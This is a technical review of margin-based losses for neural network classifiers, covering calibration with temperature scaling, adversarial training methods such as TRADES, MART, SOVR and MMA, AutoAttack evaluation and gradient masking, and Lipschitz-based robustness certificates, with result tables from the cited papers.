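The table gives their ECE in percentage points. The last column shows the network trained with cross-entropy after temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number T, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) calls this the simplest way to recalibrate a trained network. T is above 1 for an overconfident network. The scaling never changes the top class.

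| Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Margin-based smoothing | Cross-entropy, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5.85 | 2.79 | 1.16 | 2.34 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.73 | 3.17 | 1.64 | 1.86 |
| CUB-200-2011 (bird species), ResNet-101 | 6.75 | 5.16 | 2.78 | 2.00 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 22.75 | 8.07 | 5.40 | 3.01 |

Accuracy changed little, falling from 65.02 to 64.74 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet and rising from 73.09 to 74.56 per cent on the bird dataset. The choice of M mattered more for calibration. ECE on CIFAR-10 was 3.05 with M = 20 and 3.72 with M = 0.

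Liu and colleagues state that their method without rescaling beat rescaled cross-entropy in all cases, but their figures show that it did not on the bird and newsgroup datasets. Rescaling their networks as well lowered ECE on those datasets to 1.72 and 2.09, respectively, lower than with rescaled cross-entropy.

A newer comparison by Horowitz and Gal is less favourable. They trained networks with eight methods in 11 settings. Margin-based smoothing had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in all 11 before temperature scaling, but cross-entropy had the lower ECE in at least six afterwards. The table shows five of the settings.

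| Setting | Cross-entropy | Margin-based smoothing | Cross-entropy, rescaled | Margin-based smoothing, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2.46 | 2.08 | 0.64 | 1.52 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 5.90 | 3.84 | 1.61 | 1.94 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5.75 | 2.69 | 1.98 | 1.45 |
| Covertype (tabular) | 1.14 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 0.58 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5.72 | 2.11 | 2.08 | 2.56 |

Much of the original advantage therefore came from the overall scale of the logits, which a single temperature can correct more easily. However, Horowitz and Gal chose each method's settings by cross-entropy on validation data, not by ECE. On 20 Newsgroups, the method also raised accuracy from 76.9 to 82.7 per cent, which no temperature could do.

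*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) combines margin-based smoothing with a second training loss. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) instead uses the logit margin after training, learning a separate temperature for each input from the gap between its two largest logits. With two classes, if the larger logit leads by m, giving its class probability q requires a temperature of T = m/ln(q/(1 − q)), so for a given q the margin determines the temperature. The paper also plots the margin against the size of the smallest input change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needs.

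### Keeping the probabilities usable

If the probabilities matter, cross-entropy should stay the main loss and the margin term should have a small coefficient λ. In the three-class example, adding λ times the Crammer-Singer hinge with κ = 1 moves the optimal probabilities from (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) to (0.38, 0.345, 0.275) at λ = 0.1, which keeps their order. For all λ ≥ 1/3, the three optimal probabilities are equal.

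Where one class has a majority, the term can push its probability up instead. With two classes, the optimal probability is p + λ(2p − 1) while the lead is below κ. For p = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, this gives 0.98 if κ is 5. If κ is 1, cross-entropy alone produces a lead of 2.2, which is above the threshold, so only examples of the less likely class have a hinge gradient and the optimal probability drops slightly, to 0.89. A low threshold therefore distorts confident predictions less than a high one.

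Temperature scaling after training can correct general overconfidence or underconfidence, but it cannot break a tie or separate inputs that the hinge has given the same lead. It also needs held-out data similar to what the model will see in use, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that it works poorly when the two differ.

A fair evaluation of a margin term reports accuracy, cross-entropy and ECE on test data, before and after temperature scaling, for networks trained with and without the term. Cross-entropy is included because it is strictly proper, so it penalizes a network that achieves a low ECE through uninformative predictions. If several people labelled each input, it also helps to report accuracy separately on inputs where no label received more than half the votes, since a runner-up hinge is most likely to select the wrong class there.

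## Adversarial training with a margin loss, and how to test the result

Adversarial training teaches a network on images that an attack has altered to raise the network's current loss. The aim is to

minimise, over the weights, the average over training examples (x, y) of the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y).

The inner step looks for the most harmful change δ to each image, and the outer step updates the weights on the altered images. Finding the worst change exactly is intractable, so the standard method, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues described in 2018, approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

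```
for each batch (x, y):
    delta = random change within [-eps, eps]
    repeat 10 times:
        g     = gradient of inner_loss(x + delta, y) with respect to delta
        delta = delta + step * sign(g)
        clip delta to [-eps, eps] and x + delta to [0, 1]
    treat delta as a constant
    take a gradient step on the weights to lower
        the average of example_weight * outer_loss(x + delta, y)
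```

In standard adversarial training, the inner and outer losses are both cross-entropy and every example weight is 1. A margin loss can replace either loss, be added to the outer loss, or be used to set the example weights. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under attack. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for CIFAR-10 in the L∞ norm, with ε equal or very close to 8/255.

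### Finding the perturbation

With a margin loss, the inner step raises the largest incorrect logit minus the correct logit. The loss needs no threshold because ε already limits how much the image can change.

PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a larger gradient gives no advantage. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is the margin gradient multiplied by 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The two losses then produce identical steps, unless the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. With more classes, cross-entropy raises all the wrong logits in proportion to their probabilities, while the margin loss raises only the largest wrong logit.

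Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, compared three inner losses, each with two outer methods. One outer method was standard adversarial training. The other was TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019. TRADES minimises

cross-entropy on the original image + β · KL(prediction on the altered image, prediction on the original).

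KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. The second term penalizes differences between the network's predictions before and after the attack, whether or not those predictions are right. A larger β usually raises robust accuracy and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. TRADES normally uses the divergence as its inner loss too.

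Gowal and colleagues used a 28-layer Wide ResNet and ran ten inner steps. They trained two networks for each setting and kept the one with the higher robust accuracy on validation images. In half of the settings, they added 500,000 unlabelled images and used labels assigned by an ordinary classifier.

They then tested each network twice. The weaker test was 40 steps of PGD on the margin loss. The stronger test combined MultiTargeted with 100-step attacks on cross-entropy and on a rescaled margin loss. MultiTargeted is a 200-step margin attack that aims at different wrong classes on different restarts. The table's last column gives the drop in robust accuracy, in percentage points, from the weaker test to the stronger one.

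| Training data | Outer method | Inner loss | Clean accuracy | Weaker test | Stronger test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% | 3.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | KL | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% | 2.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% | 5.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 54.19% | 52.76% | 1.43 |
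| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | KL | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% | 1.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 54.47% | 51.28% | 3.19 |
| With extra images | Standard | Cross-entropy | 90.93% | 61.46% | 58.41% | 3.05 |
| With extra images | Standard | KL | 91.86% | 59.49% | 56.89% | 2.60 |
| With extra images | Standard | Margin | 90.01% | 61.53% | 55.18% | 6.35 |
| With extra images | TRADES | Cross-entropy | 89.12% | 61.25% | 58.98% | 2.27 |
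| With extra images | TRADES | KL | 88.36% | 61.11% | 59.45% | 1.66 |
| With extra images | TRADES | Margin | 86.88% | 61.37% | 57.82% | 3.55 |

Standard training with the margin loss ranks first among the six combinations under the weaker test, both with and without extra images. Under the stronger test, it ranks fifth without extra images and last with them. Gowal and colleagues call this noticeable gradient masking. TRADES reduced the masking but did not remove it.

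The drops are too large to be noise, since ten repetitions of standard training with cross-entropy varied by only about a quarter of a point. They may have occurred partly because the weaker test used the same loss as the training attack, so the networks had learned to resist that kind of attack. The stronger test also searched longer and from more starting points, and the published figures do not show which of its attacks caused the drops. Either way, the margin loss is a poor choice for the inner step. The ablation does not test a hinge in the outer step, where all six combinations used cross-entropy, with or without the divergence.

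Cross-entropy in the inner step can have the opposite weakness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, trained networks on cross-entropy perturbations of increasing size. In most of their tests, the attack could change each pixel by up to about 0.031. When the training perturbations exceeded about 0.075, some networks kept getting more accurate under cross-entropy PGD but less accurate under PGD with the margin loss. They suggest that the two losses push the search in different directions, so a network can learn to resist one and not the other. This happened only when the training perturbations were more than twice the usual size, so it is a weaker objection to cross-entropy than the ablation is to the margin loss.

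The inner step of friendly adversarial training searches for the lowest-loss perturbation that makes the network misclassify the input by at least a threshold ρ, rather than for the most harmful perturbation. The size of the misclassification is the loss for the correct label minus the lowest loss for any label. With cross-entropy, this difference equals the top logit minus the correct logit, so ρ plays the same role as Carlini and Wagner's κ. In practice, the method stops PGD at the first misclassification or up to three steps later.

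Friendly training reached 89.34 per cent accuracy on clean images with a Wide ResNet, compared with 87.30 per cent for standard training. Accuracy under the margin attack was almost equal, at 46.82 and 46.80 per cent respectively. Stopping early therefore seems to preserve clean accuracy, though these tests did not include the stronger attacks described below.

### MART's margin term

MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) puts a margin term in the outer loss. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, had noticed that images the network gets wrong even before an attack strongly affect its final robustness. For an altered image x′ their loss is

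−ln p_y(x′) − ln(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′)) + λ · KL(p(x), p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x)).

The first term is cross-entropy. The second is the margin term, for which the paper cites Carlini and Wagner's attack as a similar idea. The third is a divergence like the one in TRADES, with more weight on images that are difficult for the network.

The margin term is only loosely related to the Carlini-Wagner loss. It uses probabilities instead of logits and has no threshold, so it never becomes flat. With two classes it equals cross-entropy, so adding it doubles the loss. For the logits (2.0, 1.5, −1.0) with the first class correct, adding the term changes the gradient from (−0.40, 0.37, 0.03) to about (−0.74, 0.73, 0.01), nearly doubling it for the two leading classes. With a plain difference of probabilities, the gradient would vanish when the correct class is far behind the leading one, and the logarithm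 prevents this.

The original results were impressive. Under PGD with the margin loss, MART kept 54.87 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.29 for TRADES and 45.98 for standard training. Replacing the first two terms with ordinary cross-entropy lowered robustness substantially. Wang and colleagues also checked for gradient masking in three ways:

- A single-step attack did less damage than PGD.
- Attacks made on another network did less damage than attacks on the network itself.
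- SPSA, an attack that does not need gradients, did no better than PGD.

Most of MART's advantage disappeared in later tests. Gowal and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 51.93 per cent for MART, 51.91 for TRADES and 50.80 for standard adversarial training. With extra images, MART fell slightly below standard adversarial training, at 58.25 against 58.41 per cent. The largest gap between attacks was for a large network trained with MART, which had 71.08 per cent accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 60.63 per cent under the stronger test. MART had passed all three checks, so they cannot rule out moderate gradient masking. Neither re-evaluation tested the margin term separately, so it is unclear how much of the masking that term caused.

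### Giving difficult images more weight

Two other methods, GAIRAT and MAIL, keep cross-entropy but multiply each example's loss by a weight. GAIRAT gives more weight to images that PGD can push over the decision boundary in fewer steps. MAIL bases the weight on a probability margin, which is the correct class's probability minus the largest other probability on the altered image. The weight is sigmoid(−γ(margin − β)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the margin shrinks. β sets the midpoint of the rise, and γ sets its steepness.

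Kanai and colleagues found that most methods of this kind improved accuracy under PGD but did worse than standard adversarial training under a mixture of attacks. This happened because weighting changed the distribution of margins on training images. Standard adversarial training produces two peaks, one for easy images and one for difficult ones, but weighted training produced a single peak near zero. Both methods normalise the weights to a fixed total, so giving difficult images more weight leaves less for easy ones. As a result, the margins on easy images shrank, while those on difficult images grew only a little.

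Kanai and colleagues considered using the logit margin loss directly, but rejected it because it involves only two logits at a time and is not consistent. They chose the one-versus-the-rest loss instead:

−Z_y + sum over all k of ln(1 + exp(Z_k)).

This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It pushes the correct logit above zero and every other logit below zero, without comparing the logits. For the logits (2.0, 1.5, −1.0), its gradient is about (−0.12, 0.82, 0.27). Most of the gradient acts to lower the runner-up, because the correct logit is already well above zero.

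If training could adjust the logits directly, starting from zero, this loss would provably end up producing margins twice as large as those from cross-entropy. In real adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.87.

Larger margins could just reflect larger logits, so Kanai and colleagues also compared each margin with the logits' gradients with respect to the image. They counted the images whose margin was too small to withstand a change of size ε at the measured gradient, and found fewer with their method than with standard training. This is better evidence than the margins alone, although the slope can be steeper nearby than at the point measured.

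The full method, SOVR, uses the logit margin only to choose a loss for each image. In each batch, the images with the smallest margins get the one-versus-the-rest loss, multiplied by a coefficient, and the others get cross-entropy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, applying the one-versus-the-rest loss to 40 per cent of the images with a coefficient of 0.4 worked best. Applying it to every image increased the margins further but caused overfitting. Kanai and colleagues took the logit margin loss from earlier work on adversarial training and the one-versus-the-rest loss from work on multi-class classification, so neither came directly from Carlini and Wagner.

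The table shows their results under AutoAttack, averaged over three training runs. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. TSOVR combines SOVR with the divergence term of TRADES.

| Data and network | Standard | MART | GAIRAT | MAIL | TRADES | SOVR | TSOVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0% | 46.9% | 37.7% | 39.6% | 48.8% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 51.9% | 50.4% | 41.8% | 43.3% | 52.9% | 53.1% | 53.3% |
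| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.6% | 46.9% | 37.6% | 41.2% | 49.4% | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.7% | 23.9% | 19.8% | 16.7% | 23.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% |

SOVR beat standard training by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and the gain held under a strong test. With a million synthetic training images, it reached 60.9 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 59.3 for standard training and 60.1 for TRADES. The improvements are real but small. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, adding unlabelled images raised the robust accuracy of standard training by 7.6 points, and averaging the weights over training raised it by 1.4 points without changing the loss.

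### AutoAttack and the DLR loss

AutoAttack is the test that exposed many of these methods. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it to run with the same settings on every network, so that nobody has to tune it. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- APGD-CE is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress slows, and then resumes from the best point so far.
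- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a rescaled margin loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also for nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients.

The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) is a margin loss divided by another difference between logits:

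DLR = −(Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Z_i) / (Z_(1) − Z_(3)).

Here Z_(1) and Z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits, so the loss needs at least three classes. The attack raises this loss, which becomes positive once the network misclassifies the image. For the logits (2.0, 1.5, −1.0) with the first class correct, the loss is −0.5/3.0, or about −0.17. Adding a constant to all the logits or multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change the loss.

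Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits, and its gradient can round to zero when they are very large, as in defensively distilled networks. Croce and Hein found a network on which PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much more effective. APGD-CE left this network with 79.67 per cent accuracy, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22 per cent.

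The ordinary margin loss largely avoids this problem, since multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change the sign of its gradient. DLR was still more reliable. Across 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness, the average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.00 per cent with cross-entropy, 49.46 with the margin loss and 48.53 with DLR, where lower means a stronger attack. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. For networks trained for L2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

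Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. No single attack was enough to test every network reliably. One network had 89.48 per cent accuracy under APGD-CE but 0 per cent under targeted APGD-DLR, and another had 32.34 per cent under targeted APGD-DLR but only 20.44 per cent under Square Attack.

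### A test procedure

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. For a network trained with a margin term, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Train a baseline without the margin term, using the same architecture, data, ε and stopping rule. Repeat both runs with different random seeds, because differences of a few tenths of a point can be chance.
2. Run PGD separately on cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR, with several random starts. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. At least one attack should use a loss that training did not.
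3. Run the full AutoAttack on the whole test set and use the result as the main robustness figure. A network with random components needs the version for randomised defences, which averages gradients over repeated passes.
4. Compare a short PGD attack with the strongest result. In the ablation by Gowal and colleagues, the drop was 1.4 to 3.1 points for networks trained with cross-entropy or KL in the inner step, and 3.2 to 6.4 points with the margin loss. As a rule of thumb, a drop of more than about 5 points suggests gradient masking.
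5. Record the median logit margin and the share of exact zeros in the input gradient. Then divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and repeat the cross-entropy attack. This does not change any prediction, so if robust accuracy falls, the original figure was too high.
6. Check the gradient-free attack separately. If Square Attack succeeds on many images that survive the gradient-based attacks, the gradients are misleading.

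Researchers often stop adversarial training when robust accuracy on validation images peaks. If they measure that accuracy with a weak attack, they can end up selecting the checkpoint with the most gradient masking. Gowal and colleagues therefore recommend strong attacks for validation as well as for the final test.

### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training is still among the most effective defences, and its basic form has not changed. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same inner maximisation and outer minimisation, and adds a penalty on correlations between the network's weights. The variants it lists include softer labels, training images from diffusion models, and an extra step that perturbs the weights, but none of these is a margin hinge. The paper uses a "margin loss" only to derive a theoretical bound, where it counts the examples whose logit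 margin is at most γ.

The best-performing combinations in the experiments above also rely on cross-entropy and a divergence. Gowal and colleagues used TRADES in their final networks, together with larger models, weight averaging and a different activation function. Their largest network raised the record from 53.74 to 57.20 per cent without extra images, and from 59.53 to 65.88 per cent with them. TSOVR, the best method in most of Kanai and colleagues' comparisons, also keeps the divergence term.

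AutoAttack remains the usual test of robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the newest from 2024. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports accuracy under PGD and a 30-step Carlini-Wagner attack alongside AutoAttack, which makes any gap between weak and strong tests easier to see. TRADES needs to be tested as carefully as a margin loss does, because *Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence that TRADES can also cause gradient masking with some settings.

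## Thresholds on distance to the decision boundary

A network can meet any threshold on its logit margins by scaling up its last layer, which does not move the decision boundary. Scaling does not help it meet a threshold on the input-space margin, because it does not change the distance from an image to the boundary. But computing that distance exactly for a large network is too slow to use in training, so some methods estimate it and others use a lower bound, which also gives a guarantee for the trained network.

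### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding, Sharma and colleagues applied the hinge directly to the distance in *MMA Training*. For a correctly classified image x with label y, let d(x, y) be its input-space margin. Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training minimises

sum over correctly classified examples of max(0, d_max − d(x, y)) + β · sum over misclassified examples of J(x, y).

J is an ordinary classification loss such as cross-entropy, and β balances the two parts. The threshold d_max serves the same purpose as κ, but it is measured as a distance between images. Ding and colleagues call the first part a hinge loss and compare the method with support vector machines, so the method comes from older work on hinge losses rather than from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

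Gradient descent needs to know how d changes with the weights. Let δ* be the smallest change that reaches the boundary, so the logit margin m is zero at x + δ*. Suppose a small step on the weights raises m at that point to 0.1. The point now lies inside the correct class's region. If m falls by 2 per unit of distance in that direction, the boundary has moved away by 0.1/2 = 0.05. In general,

gradient of d = (1/s) · gradient of m at x + δ*,

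where both gradients are with respect to the weights and s is the rate at which m falls with distance. (The paper writes the formula for −m and omits a minus sign.) Increasing the distance therefore takes only an ordinary loss gradient, computed at the nearest boundary point instead of at the original image. The proof assumes smooth functions. For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues prove the weaker result that raising m at the nearest boundary point still increases the distance.

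Scaling up the logits does not help here, because m is zero at the boundary point and stays zero.

Finding δ* takes the most computation. The method runs projected gradient descent (PGD) with the perturbation size found for the same image last time, and keeps only the direction of the result. It then uses bisection along that direction to find where the loss crosses zero.

The gradient of the hard margin proved unstable because it jumps when the class with the largest competing logit changes. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced that logit with a log-sum-exp over all competing logits. With K classes, the log-sum-exp exceeds the largest competing logit by at most ln(K − 1), or 2.2 for ten classes, so the smooth boundary lies slightly closer to the image than the true one. On the smooth boundary, the correct class has a probability of one half, and the gradient of cross-entropy is half that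 of the smooth margin loss. Ding and colleagues could therefore train with plain cross-entropy at the boundary points, though this drops the factor 1/s, which varies between images.

For a correctly classified image, the final loss is one-third cross-entropy on the original image plus, if its boundary point is closer than d_max, two-thirds cross-entropy at that point. Misclassified images get ordinary cross-entropy at full weight. Without the loss on original images, the loss surface around them became so flat that PGD was worse at finding boundary points. In practice, MMA is adversarial training with a separate ε for each image, and the hinge only determines which images to include.

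### Choosing d_max

Standard adversarial training aims to make every image robust at ε, while MMA aims to increase an image's distance to the decision boundary only until it reaches d_max. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend a d_max larger than the usual ε. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 in the L∞ norm.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack of 8/255 | Attack of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
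| Standard, ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Standard, ε = 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| Standard, ε = 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, d_max = 20/255 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

MMA is much less sensitive to d_max than standard adversarial training is to ε. With d_max at 32/255, the MMA model still reached 84.36 per cent clean accuracy, although it misclassified almost every image under an attack of that size. Standard adversarial training with ε at 24/255 did no better than guessing.

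Ding and colleagues explain this failure by comparing ε with an image's current distance to the decision boundary. If ε is smaller, adversarial training with a margin loss raises a lower bound on that distance. If ε is larger, the training raises an upper bound, so the distance itself may not grow. When they increased ε gradually from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs, clean accuracy recovered to 58.36 per cent. They also measured the L2 distance from 500 training images to the boundary. After standard adversarial training with ε = 2.5, 37.8 per cent of the images were within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4 per cent after MMA with d_max = 3.

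MMA gives a small gain in robustness at any one attack size. At 8/255, the best MMA network is 0.7 points ahead of standard training and 5.7 points behind TRADES, which has about the same clean accuracy. MMA is most useful when the size of the attack is unknown. Ding and colleagues tested each image with 320 PGD attacks, most of them transferred from other networks, but did not use AutoAttack, so their robustness figures may be too high.

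### The linearised distance

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues avoided the search for a boundary point. In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, they treat the logits as linear near the image. The distance to the boundary between the correct class y and another class i is then approximately

(Z_y − Z_i) / ‖∇Z_y − ∇Z_i‖_q,

where the gradients are with respect to the image. For L2 distances the denominator is the ordinary length of the gradient difference, and for L∞ distances it is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This follows from asking how quickly a change can use up the lead Z_y − Z_i. If every pixel may change by ε, the worst change moves each pixel by ε in the harmful direction and lowers the lead by ε times that sum. Dividing the lead by the sum therefore gives the ε at which the two classes tie.

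For the linear classifier x₁ + 2x₂ at the point (1, 1), the formula gives an L2 distance of 1.34, as found earlier, and an L∞ distance of 3/3 = 1. Lowering both coordinates by 1 reaches the boundary at (0, 0). Scaling the logits changes neither distance.

Elsayed and colleagues put these distances into a hinge with threshold γ, then took either the maximum or the sum of the penalties over the competing classes. For a linear classifier, the method reduces to a support vector machine. They also applied it to hidden layers, using gradients with respect to each layer's output.

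Differentiating this loss exactly requires second derivatives, because its denominator is itself a gradient. To save memory, the denominator was recomputed at every pass but treated as a constant when updating the weights. This approximation made little difference to accuracy on MNIST. Training with this loss took 20 to 60 per cent longer than with cross-entropy.

This shortcut partly brings the scale problem back. If D is the denominator and m the lead, then

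max(0, γ − m/D) = (1/D) · max(0, γD − m).

When D is held constant, the right-hand side is an ordinary logit hinge with a separate threshold γD and weight 1/D for each image. The gradient therefore still pushes the logits to grow, but D grows with them and cancels the benefit at the next pass.

The thresholds were also much larger than the distances. On CIFAR-10, Elsayed and colleagues tried values of γ from 5,000 to 20,000, but the average estimated distance at the input layer on test images was about 100 with their loss and about 70 with cross-entropy. The hinge at that layer must therefore have been linear for practically every image.

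The reported improvements were nevertheless large. On ImageNet with ε = 0.1, a network trained with the new loss kept 44 per cent accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, compared with 33 per cent for cross-entropy. On MNIST with 80 per cent of the training labels flipped at random, accuracy was 96.4 per cent with the new loss and 93.9 per cent with cross-entropy. Unlike the result on wrong labels, the robustness results depend on the attacks used. These were only the fast gradient sign method and a repeated version of it, both of which gradient masking can defeat.

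### A comparison of simple and complex methods

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tested the linearised hinge with AutoAttack. They compared it with DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training), the method that Xu, Sun and colleagues had built on the same idea. DyART makes several changes:

- It trains with cross-entropy alone for a burn-in period, so that most images are classified correctly before the margin loss starts.
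- It penalises a correctly classified image at distance R by exp(−αR)/α if R is below γ, and ignores misclassified images.
- It finds the boundary point with FAB, an attack that applies the linear approximation repeatedly, and uses a smooth version of the boundary.
- It computes how the distance changes with the weights from a closed-form expression, as the theory behind MMA does.

Brooks and colleagues trained a VGG-16, a medium-sized convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and tested it with L∞ changes of up to 8/255. They started from the linearised hinge, added some of DyART's components, and tuned the learning rate for each version. They applied the hinge only at the input layer and only to the strongest competitor. To isolate the loss, they left out the weight averaging and the ten million synthetic images used in the original DyART experiments. For each method with a margin loss, the table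 shows the network that did best under APGD-CE, the cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Linearised hinge | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, λ = 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
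| With FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB distances and smooth boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Under APGD-CE alone, the simple method with λ = 1,000 looks much more robust than DyART. But AutoAttack fools the simple method's model on almost every image, a clear case of gradient masking by a margin loss. DyART's accuracy is only 0.28 points lower under AutoAttack than under APGD-CE, but its clean accuracy is 16 points below that of ordinary training.

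Brooks and colleagues conclude that the exponential penalty is very beneficial because it pushes hardest on the smallest distances, but their own settings make this doubtful. With α = 3 and γ = 16/255, the slope of the penalty only falls from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the threshold, so the penalty is nearly as straight as a hinge. At λ = 25, it also did no better than the hinge. The improvement came when they raised λ to 1,000, and they never tried the plain hinge with λ above 25.

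They suspect that DyART owes its robustness to its more accurate gradient. This is plausible, since the simple method has the same gradient as a reweighted logit hinge. But no run changed only the gradient, and the experiment covers one architecture and one dataset. On this evidence, estimating the distance more accurately helps little unless the weight update also follows the gradient of that distance.

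### From a logit margin to a guaranteed radius

Even a good search can miss the nearest boundary point. A Lipschitz constant avoids this problem because it bounds the effect of every change to the input. If the map from images to logits has Lipschitz constant L, with both measured in the Euclidean norm, a change δ to the image moves the logit vector by at most L‖δ‖.

To overturn the prediction, the change has to lower the winning logit, raise a competing one, or do both. Let the winning logit fall by a and the competing logit rise by b. The lead shrinks by a + b, and the Lipschitz bound requires a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². Under this constraint, a + b is largest when a = b = L‖δ‖/√2, so the lead can shrink by at most √2 · L‖δ‖. The runner-up's logit is closest to the winning logit, so if the change is too small to close that gap, it is too small to close the gap for any other class.

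A logit margin m thus guarantees that the prediction stays the same for every change shorter than

m / (√2 · L).

Turned round, this gives the threshold needed for a radius ε:

κ = √2 · L · ε.

With L = 1, κ is about 0.20 for ε = 36/255, a common test radius, and 1.41 for ε = 1. The logits (2.0, 1.5, −1.0) have a margin of 0.5, which certifies a radius of 0.35 if L = 1 but only 0.035 if L = 10.

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) treats the same kind of certificate for general norms. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give a version in which the factor √2 becomes 2 when both images and logits are measured in the L∞ norm. This factor of 2 is why L∞ distance nets need a margin above 2ε.

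The certificate guarantees a stable prediction, which may still be wrong, so certified accuracy here counts only correct predictions with a margin above √2 · L · ε. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of size ε.

### Lipschitz-margin training

Nearly every ordinary image classifier has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant is usually unknown and any computable bound on it is large. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the √2 bound and based a training method on it. The user chooses a radius c. At each training step, the method estimates the Lipschitz constant L, adds √2 · c · L to every logit except the correct one, and computes the usual loss from the adjusted logits.

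With cross-entropy, this is the same as lowering the correct logit by κ, except that κ now changes with the network. If training doubles all the logits, L and the threshold also double, so scaling the logits cannot bring an image over the threshold. Tsuzuku and colleagues cite work on generalisation for their margin and use the Carlini-Wagner method only as an attack.

Lipschitz-Margin Training bounds L by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers. For a linear layer the constant is the spectral norm, and estimating it takes about as much computation as adding one image to each batch. The product can be a very loose bound. In an ordinary small network, it was about 40 times the largest sensitivity found by direct search. After Lipschitz-margin training the ratio was 1.42, so the training improved the bound as well as the margins.

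The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. An attack on the ordinary network found adversarial examples at a median distance of 0.97, so at least half the images now had a certified radius larger than that distance.

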